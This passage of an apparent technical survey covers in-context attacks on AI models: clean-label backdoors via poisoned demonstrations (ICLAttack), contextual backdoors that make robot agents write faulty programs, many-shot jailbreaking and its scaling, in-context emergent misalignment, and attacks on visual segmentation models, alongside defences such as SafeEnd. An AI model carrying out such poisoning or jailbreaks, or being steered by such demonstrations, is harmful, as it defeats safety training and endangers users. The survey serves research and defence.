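In the form described above, the trigger must appear in both the demonstrations and the query. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a spam filter run by a third party, where users can only submit messages and someone secretly tampers with the demonstrations. A spammer who knows the trigger can then use it to get messages through. The same attack could start from a shared prompt library, as long as the poisoned demonstrations reach the prompt together and the attacker can submit content later.

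The other form hides the trigger in the template. The attacker rewords the phrase that introduces the label, such as "Sentiment:", in some demonstrations of the target class and uses the same rewording for the query. The user's text doesn't change, and every query placed in that template should get the attacker's label. Users are less likely to notice this form, but it requires more control over the system, because the attacker must change how each query is presented. Someone with that much control could often change the answer after the model returns it.

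### Success rates and controls

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three classification tasks: film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID) and news topics (AG's News). The attacker's labels were "negative", "not offensive" and "world". The attack success rate is the share of items from other classes that received the attacker's label. Each prompt had roughly 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of which carried the trigger.

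The paper reports an average success rate of 95.0% on OPT models. Its results for the five models with 1.3 to 30 billion weights average 96.4%. The table shows part of the range on film reviews, in percent.

| Model (billions of weights) | Clean accuracy before attack | Success, trigger in text | Success, trigger in template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (1.3) | 88.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| OPT (6.7) | 91.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
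| OPT (30) | 94.5 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| OPT (66) | 92.9 | 98.2 | 81.9 |
| Falcon (7) | 82.9 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Falcon (40) | 89.5 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Falcon (180) | 93.0 | 86.6 | 80.8 |

Larger models had little added protection against the attack. Its success rate fell steadily with model size among the Falcon models, but even the largest gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of positive reviews. The OPT models showed no clear trend with size when the trigger was in the text.

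Clean accuracy barely changed. Across the five smaller OPT models, it averaged 91.3% on film reviews without the attack, 91.7% with triggers in the text and 90.7% with triggers in the template. The largest loss on any task was 7.8 percentage points, for GPT-Neo-2.7B on news topics.

When the trigger was in the text, the attack's success rate rose quickly as the number of poisoned demonstrations increased, and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. The template form of the attack exceeded 80% even with the fewest poisoned demonstrations.

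In a control experiment, the demonstrations were clean and only the query contained the trigger. Three OPT models then classified just 1.0% to 2.6% of positive reviews as negative, so the poisoned demonstrations caused the effect. No experiment ended the query with a different sentence, so it is unclear whether the models had learned this particular trigger or would respond to any added sentence.

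The perfect attack success rates on OLID are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they seem. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 858 posts, 239 of them offensive. On that set, a model with no backdoor that always answered "not offensive" would have a clean accuracy of 72.1% and an attack success rate of 100%. OPT-1.3B scored exactly 72.1% before the attack, and the other OPT models up to 30 billion weights scored between 72.8% and 76.7%. Zhao and colleagues report the trigger-only control for film reviews but not for OLID, so it is unclear how many offensive posts the models already missed.

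### What "universal" covers

"Universal" in the paper's title refers to the range of vulnerable models. The trigger is not universal in the earlier sense of a string that works on its own against almost any input, because it does almost nothing without the poisoned demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 open models from four groups of developers, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. On five OPT models, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average when the trigger was a sentence, 72% when it was an unusual sentence structure and 52% when it was a rare word. Most of the largest models were tested only on the film reviews. Each dataset had a single target label, and all three tasks were classification in English. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of demonstrations affects the results.

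They also tested GPT-4 on Chinese summarisation and report 92.7% success. But for that test they changed the demonstrations' outputs and added biased instructions, so the result is not evidence for the clean-label attack.

### Weaker results in a later test

Ren and colleagues repeated ICLAttack and found it less reliable. On film reviews, their results for OPT-6.7B, OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B match the original results for triggers in the text to two decimal places, so they presumably used the same method. But the attack's success rate fell from 97.9% to 33.7% for GPT-Neo-2.7B and from 98.4% to 71.7% for GPT-J-6B. On news topics, the rate for GPT-J-6B fell from 94.4% to 26.3%. Ren and colleagues do not explain the differences, some of which may be due to a different choice of demonstrations.

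Among newer models, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of film reviews with Llama-2-7B but only 47.6% with Llama-3-8B. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, success ranged from 5.6% to 11.8% across film reviews and news topics. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, since there was no trigger-only control. The attacker made no reported attempt to adapt the demonstrations to these models, so the low figures don't show that a determined attacker would fail.

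Newer models can be more vulnerable to some backdoors in the prompt. In BadChain, another attack that Ren and colleagues tested, the demonstrations include worked reasoning with an extra, wrong step and a wrong answer. On arithmetic problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer 8.3% of the time, and Llama-3-8B gave it 69.1% of the time. The more capable model may have been easier to manipulate because reaching the attacker's answer depends on first solving the problem correctly.

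No test of ICLAttack on a model released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published.

### Defences

The table shows the results of Zhao and colleagues' attack against five defences, averaged over the five smaller OPT models on film reviews. The clean-accuracy column is for triggers in the text.

| Defence | Success, trigger in text | Success, trigger in template | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
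| None | 94.3% | 96.0% | 91.7% |
| ONION word filter | 87.0% | 98.2% | 88.4% |
| Translation into German and back | 93.6% | 83.5% | 88.6% |
| Rewriting the sentence structure | 67.7% | 89.3% | 79.1% |
| Added clean demonstrations | 83.7% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Corrective instruction | 94.4% | 93.5% | 90.1% |

ONION, the word filter described earlier, removes little from a fluent sentence. Its small average benefit comes entirely from OPT-30B, where attack success fell from 85.2% to 44.7%. Attack success rose slightly on average across the other four models. Translation preserves the trigger's meaning, which may be enough for the model to recognise it.

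Ren and colleagues' own defence, ICLShield, also adds clean demonstrations, choosing half for their similarity to the poisoned prompt and half for how confidently the model predicts their correct label. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, this cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 92.2% to 36.0%, while randomly chosen demonstrations helped much less. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 47.6% to 17.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. Some other models lost much more accuracy. OPT-66B lost 19 points of clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

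In the invented example above, the most useful addition would be a favourable review that contains [PATTERN] and is labelled "positive", because the pattern rule would mislabel it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write such a review deliberately. Choosing examples similar to the poisoned prompt may be a rough substitute.

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) fine-tunes the model to recognise suspicious demonstrations. It was designed for attacks like BadChain, where the poisoned reasoning contains an extra, visibly wrong step. The training examples teach the model to point out that step and ignore it. Clean-label demonstrations contain no wrong step, so the protection may not carry over to them.

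### Backdoors implanted by fine-tuning

ICLAttack was partly a response to *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which put the backdoor in the model's weights. The attacker in that paper publishes a tampered model and has no control over the prompts that people later write for it. The backdoor must therefore work with any reasonable prompt for the chosen task, and the model must still learn other tasks from demonstrations.

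The attacker fine-tunes an existing model on clean examples and on examples that pair the trigger with the target label. A penalty keeps the weights close to their original values. With film reviews as the target task, the attack succeeded 48% of the time on a model with 1.3 billion weights, 99% with 2.7 billion and 100% with 6 billion. Results on other tasks were less consistent. On a 14-topic task, the attack succeeded 2%, 9% and 81% of the time on the same three models.

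The largest model gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time with each of 12 prompt wordings that the attacker had not used in training. Prompts with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher attack success, so a user who looks for the most accurate prompt would tend to strengthen the backdoor.

When the attacker targeted film reviews, the tampering also lowered the largest model's score for translating German into English from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. ICLAttack changes no weights, so it leaves the model's other abilities intact. Its effect ends when someone replaces the prompt, whereas an implanted backdoor stays until someone retrains the model.

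Kandpal and colleagues found, however, that 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text were enough to remove the backdoor on two of three text collections. Attack success there fell from 97% to 13% or less, compared with 6% for the original model. On the third, it fell only to 37%. The triggers that Xu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived fine-tuning, but their study used a different model, attack and kind of fine-tuning.

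A user who can't retrain the model has fewer options, but one who knows the trigger can add it to the demonstrations while keeping their correct labels. This reduced attack success, though less in larger models. The result is consistent with the idea that a model's output depends on the relative influence of its prompt and its training.

### Demonstrations that teach a model to write faulty programs

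A wrong label does limited harm if a person reviews it, but a language model can do more harm when it writes programs that control a robot. Developers typically show the model a few instructions with matching programs, then ask it to write a program for a new instruction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned these demonstrations in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*.

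The attack needs two cues, a chosen everyday word in the instruction and a chosen object in view of the robot's camera. The word is meant to make the model write a program that calls a function supplied by the attacker. The function has an ordinary name and normally does its job, but when the camera sees the object, hidden code in the function makes the robot misbehave, for example by throwing away someone's phone.

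The attacker must therefore tamper with the demonstrations, install the function in the robot's software (perhaps through an update) and place the object where the robot will see it. The model never writes the harmful code. An attacker who can install a function may not need the language model, though the poisoned demonstrations limit the attack to certain instructions and so make it harder to notice.

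Liu and colleagues used other language models to rewrite the demonstrations repeatedly until the attack worked well. They tested it mainly on GPT-3.5-turbo, with half of the demonstrations poisoned. An attack counted as successful if the agent misbehaved when both cues were present. The false-activation rate is the share of programs that contained the defect even though the instruction lacked the trigger word. They compared their attack with a version of ICLAttack adapted to writing programs.

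| Task | Success | False activation | Success, adapted ICLAttack | False activation, adapted ICLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 82.5% | 7.5% | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Moving objects | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning about image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 67.2% | 56.0% |
| Questions about images | 86.6% | 7.1% | 70.1% | 24.9% |
| Image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 53.0% | 37.1% |
| Tagging objects | 92.5% | 9.4% | 68.3% | 59.8% |

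The adapted ICLAttack's success rates do not reflect how often it activated without the trigger word. On image pairs, it produced defective programs in more than half of such cases, so the model had mostly learned to call the function regardless of the instruction. The rewriting mattered a great deal, since the attack succeeded only 20.6% of the time on the same task with randomly chosen demonstrations. Poisoning a larger share of the demonstrations raised both success and false activation, and Google's Gemini had higher rates of both than GPT-3.5-turbo (94.3% and 19.0%).

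Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on vehicles. A small laboratory robot failed in 90% to 100% of runs with the object present, depending on the task, but it also failed in 20% to 25% of runs without it. A full-size autonomous vehicle hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the object present. In the other two, the camera did not recognise the object. The vehicle did not hit the boxes in any run without the object. With only ten runs, the true collision rate with the object is uncertain (roughly 44% to 97%), but it is clearly higher than without it.

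Most of the tested defences did little. ONION flagged the trigger word in only 2 of 20 instructions, because the word was common and suited the task. Adding up to eight clean demonstrations reduced the attack's success rate only to 80.6%. Five experienced programmers read 20 of the generated programs and found nothing suspicious, because the defect was inside a function they couldn't see. Once they could read all the code, they caught 65% of the defective programs, taking an average of 15.4 minutes each. Reviewing the functions once, before the model can call them, would probably take less time than checking every program.

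Evidence on newer code-writing models comes from backdoors in the weights. *Kerkoporta* (2026) trained such backdoors into two Qwen3.5 coding agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 94.8% and 84.1% of the time on tasks unlike those used in training. Success fell to 1.0% and 0% when the poisoned training examples left out the reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the attacker's goal. A developer who monitors such an agent's written reasoning might therefore have a chance of catching the backdoor, at least in models of this size.

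## Harmful demonstrations and jailbreaks of chat models

The poisoned demonstrations in the previous section taught models to do things they had no training to refuse. Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for weapons instructions or targeted abuse. An attacker can work against that training by filling the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then adding the request they want answered.

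Harmful demonstrations can succeed because safety training makes refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request that arrives alone, but does not add a rule that overrides the rest of the prompt. The model still predicts each word from all the text before it, so a transcript in which the assistant has already complied fifty times makes compliance more likely.

### From a few examples to hundreds

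Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, measured how the effect grows with the number of examples. They tested models on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests they used after five examples, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. The small open models in the study could fit only 10 or 15 examples in their context windows (the longest input a model accepts), which held about 4,000 tokens.

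Soon after, as context windows grew much longer, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with hundreds of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Attacks on Claude 2.0 that failed completely with 5 examples worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) adopt the harmful answers to yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. These results do not measure today's models.

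The attacker in this study doesn't need gradients or access to the weights, but must be able to supply the earlier turns of the conversation. Developer APIs allowed this, but the ChatGPT and Claude.ai applications did not.

The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request. When that request concerned deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from a mix of subjects other than deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The model apparently learns to comply with harmful requests in general only when the examples are varied.

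### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the attack by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Averaged over many requests, the loss after $n$ examples followed

$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is a lower limit on the loss, regardless of the number of examples. This is a power law, so each doubling of $n$ multiplies the loss by the same factor (ignoring $K$).

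Suppose a model does a harmless task, answering trivia questions after seeing $n$ solved ones, with the invented values $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With 16 examples, the loss is $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$, so the model assigns the correct answer to a typical question a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Doubling the examples to 32 multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.5}$, or 0.71, and raises the probability to 49%. Doubling them again to 64 raises it to 61%. Each improvement takes twice as many new examples as the one before. On logarithmic axes, the plot of loss against $n$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

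Anil and colleagues found such power-law curves on six harmless benchmarks, including TriviaQA, as well as on their harmful tasks. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defence that disabled the mechanism would also stop users from teaching the model useful tasks. The shared shape is only suggestive, however, because quite different processes can produce power laws, which also describe how models improve with more pretraining.

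The loss also does not measure how often a jailbreak succeeds. A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model is certain to comply, because the model could word it in many ways. In the deception experiments, the loss stayed above 500. Anil and colleagues therefore also sampled replies and used a classifier to count the harmful ones. However, the loss shows progress towards a jailbreak long before the first harmful reply appears.

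Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper curves and needed fewer examples. Larger models are often better at learning harmless tasks from examples too, which fits the idea that these jailbreaks and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism.

### Why safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked how the number of examples in the prompt affected the likelihood of a harmful answer while models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two usual stages of safety training. Both stages made the harmful answer less likely at every tested length, but additional examples still made it more likely at the same rate as before.

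The slope matters more, as the numbers from the trivia example show. If they described a harmful answer, its loss would reach 1 after 16 examples. Safety training that doubles $C$ to 8 would raise the number needed to 64, while halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 would raise it to 256, and an $\alpha$ of zero would make the examples useless. The fourfold increase from doubling $C$ gives real protection to a model with a short context window, but much less to models whose windows have grown to hundreds or thousands of times their former length. Combining the examples with another jailbreak can also lower the curve and cancel part of the gain.

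More specific training gave the same result. Anil and colleagues trained a model to respond harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. The training raised the curve but hardly changed its slope. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts did no better. Anthropic concluded in its blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that this kind of training had only delayed the jailbreak.

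The conclusion about much longer prompts comes from extrapolating the line, because no training prompt had more than ten examples. Training on prompts with hundreds of examples might flatten the slope. Anil and colleagues say a different kind of fine-tuning could work, though they expect it to be hard to do without side effects.

### Warnings and examples of refusal

Changing the prompt worked better as a defence than changing the weights. In a test with 205 harmful examples and requests about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding text before and after the prompt that warned the model against jailbreaks reduced this to 2%. The trend was similar for shorter attacks. But Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful to ordinary users, and a test on one category of request is weak evidence of how well the warnings would work against attacks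 designed to get round them. Anthropic said at the time that it had put some mitigations in place and was still studying how prompt-based ones affected usefulness.

The same test included a defence that Wei and colleagues had proposed, in which the developer starts every conversation with one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. The reasoning is that if examples of compliance make a model less likely to refuse, examples of refusal should make it more likely to.

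Adding refusals to the prompt often worked against other kinds of jailbreak. One attack adds a suffix found by a gradient search on models other than the target. Its success rate on Vicuna-7b fell from 60% to 12% with one refusal and to 4% with two. Another attack uses a second language model to reword the request. Two refusals lowered its success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When the attacker could run the gradient search on the defended model, refusals lowered the average success rate on three open models from 65% to 40%.

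Adding two refusals to the prompt changed Vicuna's average score on a set of language tasks from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. Those tasks do not test whether a model starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The defence failed when the attacker supplied many examples of compliance. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Vicuna when the refusals came before the harmful examples.

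| Refusals in the prompt | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

In the later test, refusals lowered the success rate of the attack with 205 harmful examples only from 61% to 54%. Wei and colleagues had suggested putting the refusals after the existing conversation instead, and this made a large difference.

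### SafeEnd: one refusal at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026) describes SafeEnd, a defence that adds one fixed example of a harmful request being explicitly refused after the user's request. SafeEnd needs no training and no access to the model's internals. The table gives the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The middle column shows the rate with the older defence, which uses ten safety examples.

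| Model | No defence | Older defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

SafeEnd helped the two larger commercial models less because they were already fairly resistant. It helped them more against attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. One such attack succeeded on 89.3% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both multi-turn attacks to 0% on all four models, on both HarmBench and AdvBench.

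The paper presents the undefended figures in its table as results with 32 harmful examples, but they may be peak rates. In its test of different prompt lengths, attacks on undefended Qwen succeeded 22.0% of the time with 32 examples and reached 39.5% only with 256. With SafeEnd, success stayed at or below about 4% at every length from 32 to 256 examples. All the attacks in the main comparison predate the defence, and one designed around a closing refusal might do better.

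The defence had little measured effect on ordinary use. No score fell by more than 0.7 points on seven benchmarks of reasoning, instruction-following and long documents. On Llama, the extra example added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 harmful examples. The share of harmless requests that Llama wrongly refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. For Qwen, it rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. An alternative defence that retrains the model raised Llama's rates to 28.0% and 17.0%.

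The refusal's effect depended mostly on its position. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the same refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. Position may also partly explain why, in the 2024 test, the warning on both sides of the prompt worked and the refusals placed only at the front did not. In the jailbreak experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues also found that clean demonstrations helped far more at the end.

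### The attack as temporary fine-tuning

The SafeEnd paper explains the attack as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning, citing the shift in internal states mentioned earlier. The researchers measured these states at the end of the prompt in Llama and Qwen, then projected them onto two dimensions chosen to separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. After one harmful example, the state for a harmful request was among those for other harmful requests, but after 16 it was entirely within the harmless group.

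The paper then extends the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, which the section on linear models introduced, to this movement. To a first approximation, $N$ examples shift the internal state $Z$ for a request $x$ by

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th harmful answer and $\eta$ is a step size. One step of actual fine-tuning on the same answers would push the state in the same direction. The refusal at the end is supposed to supply a push the other way.

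The formula does not explain why more examples make the attack stronger. It divides by $N$, so ten identical examples produce the same shift as one unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. The movement also can't be the whole cause of compliance, because Qwen's states had crossed over at 16 examples, yet the model still refused most requests at 32.

Another problem with the account of the defence is that Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can't change the states already computed for the request. It can only affect later computation. SafeEnd might work simply because a refusal is the last thing before the reply, although the low rate of wrongful refusals shows that the model does not just copy it.

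### Narrow examples, broadly harmful answers

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker asks for harmful content, but harmful examples can also make a model misbehave when the question is innocent. Researchers first saw this in fine-tuning, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) reported that examples in the prompt can cause the same effect without changing the model's weights. Afonin and colleagues explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

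Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what "following the context" means here. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, all about money or all about extreme sports. The advice appeared either as an assistant's past answers, in a format that invited another, or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and a second model judged the replies.

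The advice produced misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often when presented as past answers than when presented as documents (30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports). With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. In one case, the model answered a question about loneliness after moving abroad by advising the user to cut off existing social support. When the same material was presented as documents, the model suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

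Other experiments separated the content from the invitation to continue it. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the 35 questions left after that filter.

| Documents | Instruction | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Continue in this style | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Continue in this style | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Harmful text therefore had almost no broad effect unless the prompt also presented it as behaviour to continue. This is partly unsurprising, because a model that follows instructions will be reckless if told to imitate recklessness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain the interaction. The original comparison is more informative because it contained no such instruction, only a format that implied one.

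Grok 4.1 also showed the effect, but it mostly ignored an instruction to continue harmful text that came from a tool instead of from its own earlier turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. On Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often, which is the opposite of the pattern in many-shot jailbreaking.

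These results matter for systems that retrieve text from a store attackers can write to. When Gemini received a mixture of safe and harmful documents as evidence, 1.0% of its answers to finance questions and 2.6% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the documents' style, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. Two such attacks produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. With a developer message marking the text as untrusted evidence, there were no misaligned answers among the 105 in each of four tests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against this message.

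### Examples as evidence about how to behave

Another explanation treats each example as evidence about which of two behaviours the model should show. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, developed it for models that accept images as well as text. They describe such a model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely but does not remove it. After $k$ harmful examples, its probability is

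$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\alpha\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the slope of the power law) is the evidence each harmful example adds. With the invented values $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability is 7% after four examples, 36% after eight and 80% after twelve. Safe examples subtract evidence, so adding four with the same weight to the twelve harmful ones returns the probability to 36%. The calculation resembles Ren and colleagues' competition between two rules in the previous section.

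Wei and colleagues had used a similar mixture to explain why one or two refusals can be so effective. Their theorem gives a number of examples sufficient to bring the model close to its harmful or safe mode. That number grows with $\ln(1/\lambda)$ for harmful examples but only with $\ln(1/(1-\lambda))$ for safe ones, which is almost zero when $\lambda$ is small. But a model with a small $\lambda$ is already close to its safe mode and needs no refusals. The theorem is less informative about a model that an attack has already pushed towards its harmful mode, which is when the defence is needed.

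Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on requests from SafetyBench, a set covering 13 prohibited uses. The table shows the success rate on four of them when both images and text had adversarial changes.

| Model | No examples | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.3% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 38.2% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
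| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.6% | 41.5% | 50.2% | 56.9% |

The attack also altered the request itself, so it often succeeded with no examples. Adding examples raised the success rate by about 32 percentage points on both GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The share of harmful examples also mattered. On GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 48.4% of the time when all eight examples were harmful, 31.9% when four were, and 17.1% when two were. The last figure is slightly below the rate with no examples, as one would expect if safe examples count as evidence against the harmful mode.

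The exact figures warrant some caution. For attacks on images, the published spread across five runs is identical to two decimal places for all seven models in two experiments, one with no examples and one in which a quarter of the examples were harmful. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce that.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a formula to some of their measurements and used it to predict others, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. This gives the formula only limited support. The fitted version adds the number of harmful examples, their share, their strength and their variety, whereas the theory multiplies the number by the share, and almost any smooth increasing curve might have predicted the remaining points well. The internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B fit two clusters better than one, three or four, but the researchers had collected them under different kinds of context,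 which alone could create clusters.

Zhang and colleagues' defence uses a separate detector to estimate the risk of each input. It leaves low-risk inputs alone, refuses the riskiest and inserts safe examples just before the request in uncertain cases. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 58.5% to 28.0%, while the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding safe examples to every input was worse on both measures, with a success rate of 42.0% and an average score of 70.3. The researchers say the defence may be weaker when the harmful examples are highly varied.

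### Which explanation fits better?

Under both explanations, harmful examples can accumulate and safe ones can cancel them, so the success of a refusal in the prompt isn't evidence for one over the other. The explanations are also compatible, since a model could carry out the reweighting through a shift in its internal states. The attention capture found with universal suffixes could also contribute, but none of these experiments tested it.

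The finding about documents fits the evidence account more easily than a fine-tuning account. An assistant's past answers are evidence of how it behaves, while a document with the same wording is mostly evidence of what somebody else wrote. A fine-tuning account needs the extra assumption that the format determines which text the model learns from. The comparison is indirect because Liu and colleagues measured answers to innocent questions, not compliance with harmful requests.

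The power law is harder to reconcile with the evidence account, at least if every example counts equally. In the invented case above, the negative logarithm of the harmful mode's probability falls from 0.22 after 12 examples to 0.0006 after 24, whereas a power law with a slope of 0.5 would lower it only to 0.16. To fit the power law, each later example must therefore add less evidence. Zhang and colleagues allow for this when examples are similar, and their data on GPT-5.4 are consistent with it. Successive groups of four examples added 0.84, 0.42 and 0.20 in the formula's logarithmic units. A limit on how often the harmful mode itself produces a harmful answer could also cause this pattern.

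Neither simple formula accounts for position, because both add up the examples' contributions regardless of order. Yet SafeEnd's refusal worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they spread the examples over several turns of conversation, and concluded that timing does not matter. But their experiment did not test whether a safe example has more effect when it comes last.

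## Image segmentation from visual examples

The examples in a jailbreak prompt show a chat model how to behave. Some image models can also be shown a task through an example, given as a pair of pictures. This is called visual in-context learning. One such task is segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a photo to an object or a category. To find the dogs in a set of photos, a user supplies one photo of a dog and a copy in which the dog is red and everything else is black. For each new photo, the model returns a picture with the dogs in red.

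### Painter and SegGPT

*Images Speak in Images* (Wang, Wang et al., 2022) introduced Painter, a model that treats most vision tasks as filling in a missing picture. Its input has four panels: a demonstration photo, its output, the query photo and a blank for the query's output. To train the model, the researchers joined two photos and their outputs from the same task, hid 75% of the output area and had the model restore it. In use, the query's whole output is hidden.

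Any result that can be drawn as an image can be an output. To show depth, Painter turns distances from 0 to 10 metres into grey levels from 0 to 255, so a wall 4 metres away gets level 102. To show categories, it gives each one a colour. For the 150 categories in the ADE20K dataset, it writes the category's number in base 6 and multiplies each of the three digits by 42 to get the amounts of red, green and blue. Category 100 is 244 in base 6, so its colour is (84, 168, 168). To separate individual objects, it colours each one according to its position in the photo.

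These codes are the same in every prompt, so Painter can learn them in training, and the demonstration mainly shows which task to do. Choosing the best demonstrations instead of random ones raised Painter's mean IoU (intersection over union) on ADE20K only from 49.3 to 49.9. Mean IoU is the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories.

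In *SegGPT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed colours with random ones. They recoloured the categories or objects in each training sample, using the same colours in the demonstration and the query. The model, also called SegGPT, can't learn in advance that dogs are red, so it has to take the colour from the demonstration. On FSS-1000, a benchmark neither model was trained on, SegGPT scored 85.6 with one demonstration, compared with 61.7 for Painter. On ADE20K, SegGPT scored 10.3 points lower than Painter, which they attribute to the harder training task.

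### Fading and merging objects

SegGPT's flexibility is a problem for an attacker who alters a photo without knowing which demonstration will accompany it. One demonstration might lead the model to colour two people red and blue, and another yellow and purple. If the attacker altered the photo to produce one exact picture in red and blue, that target is wrong when the demonstration uses other colours.

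*Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) presented prompt-independent attacks on models that users prompt with points or boxes on the photo itself. In *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for alterations to a photo that work with any demonstration. Their attacker can submit photos with their own demonstrations and see the returned pictures, but can't see the model's weights or gradients. Later, someone else runs the altered photo through the same system with a different demonstration. In most experiments, the attacker could change colour values only in and around the objects, each by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

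Hu and colleagues chose two aims that make sense whatever colours the demonstration uses. One is to fade the objects into the background, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{fade} = \frac{1}{3|R|}\sum_{u \in R}\lVert y_u - c_{bg}\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $R$ is a slightly enlarged version of the region where the clean output showed objects, $y_u$ is the output colour at pixel $u$, and $c_{bg}$ is the background colour. The loss reaches zero when every pixel in $R$ has the background colour.

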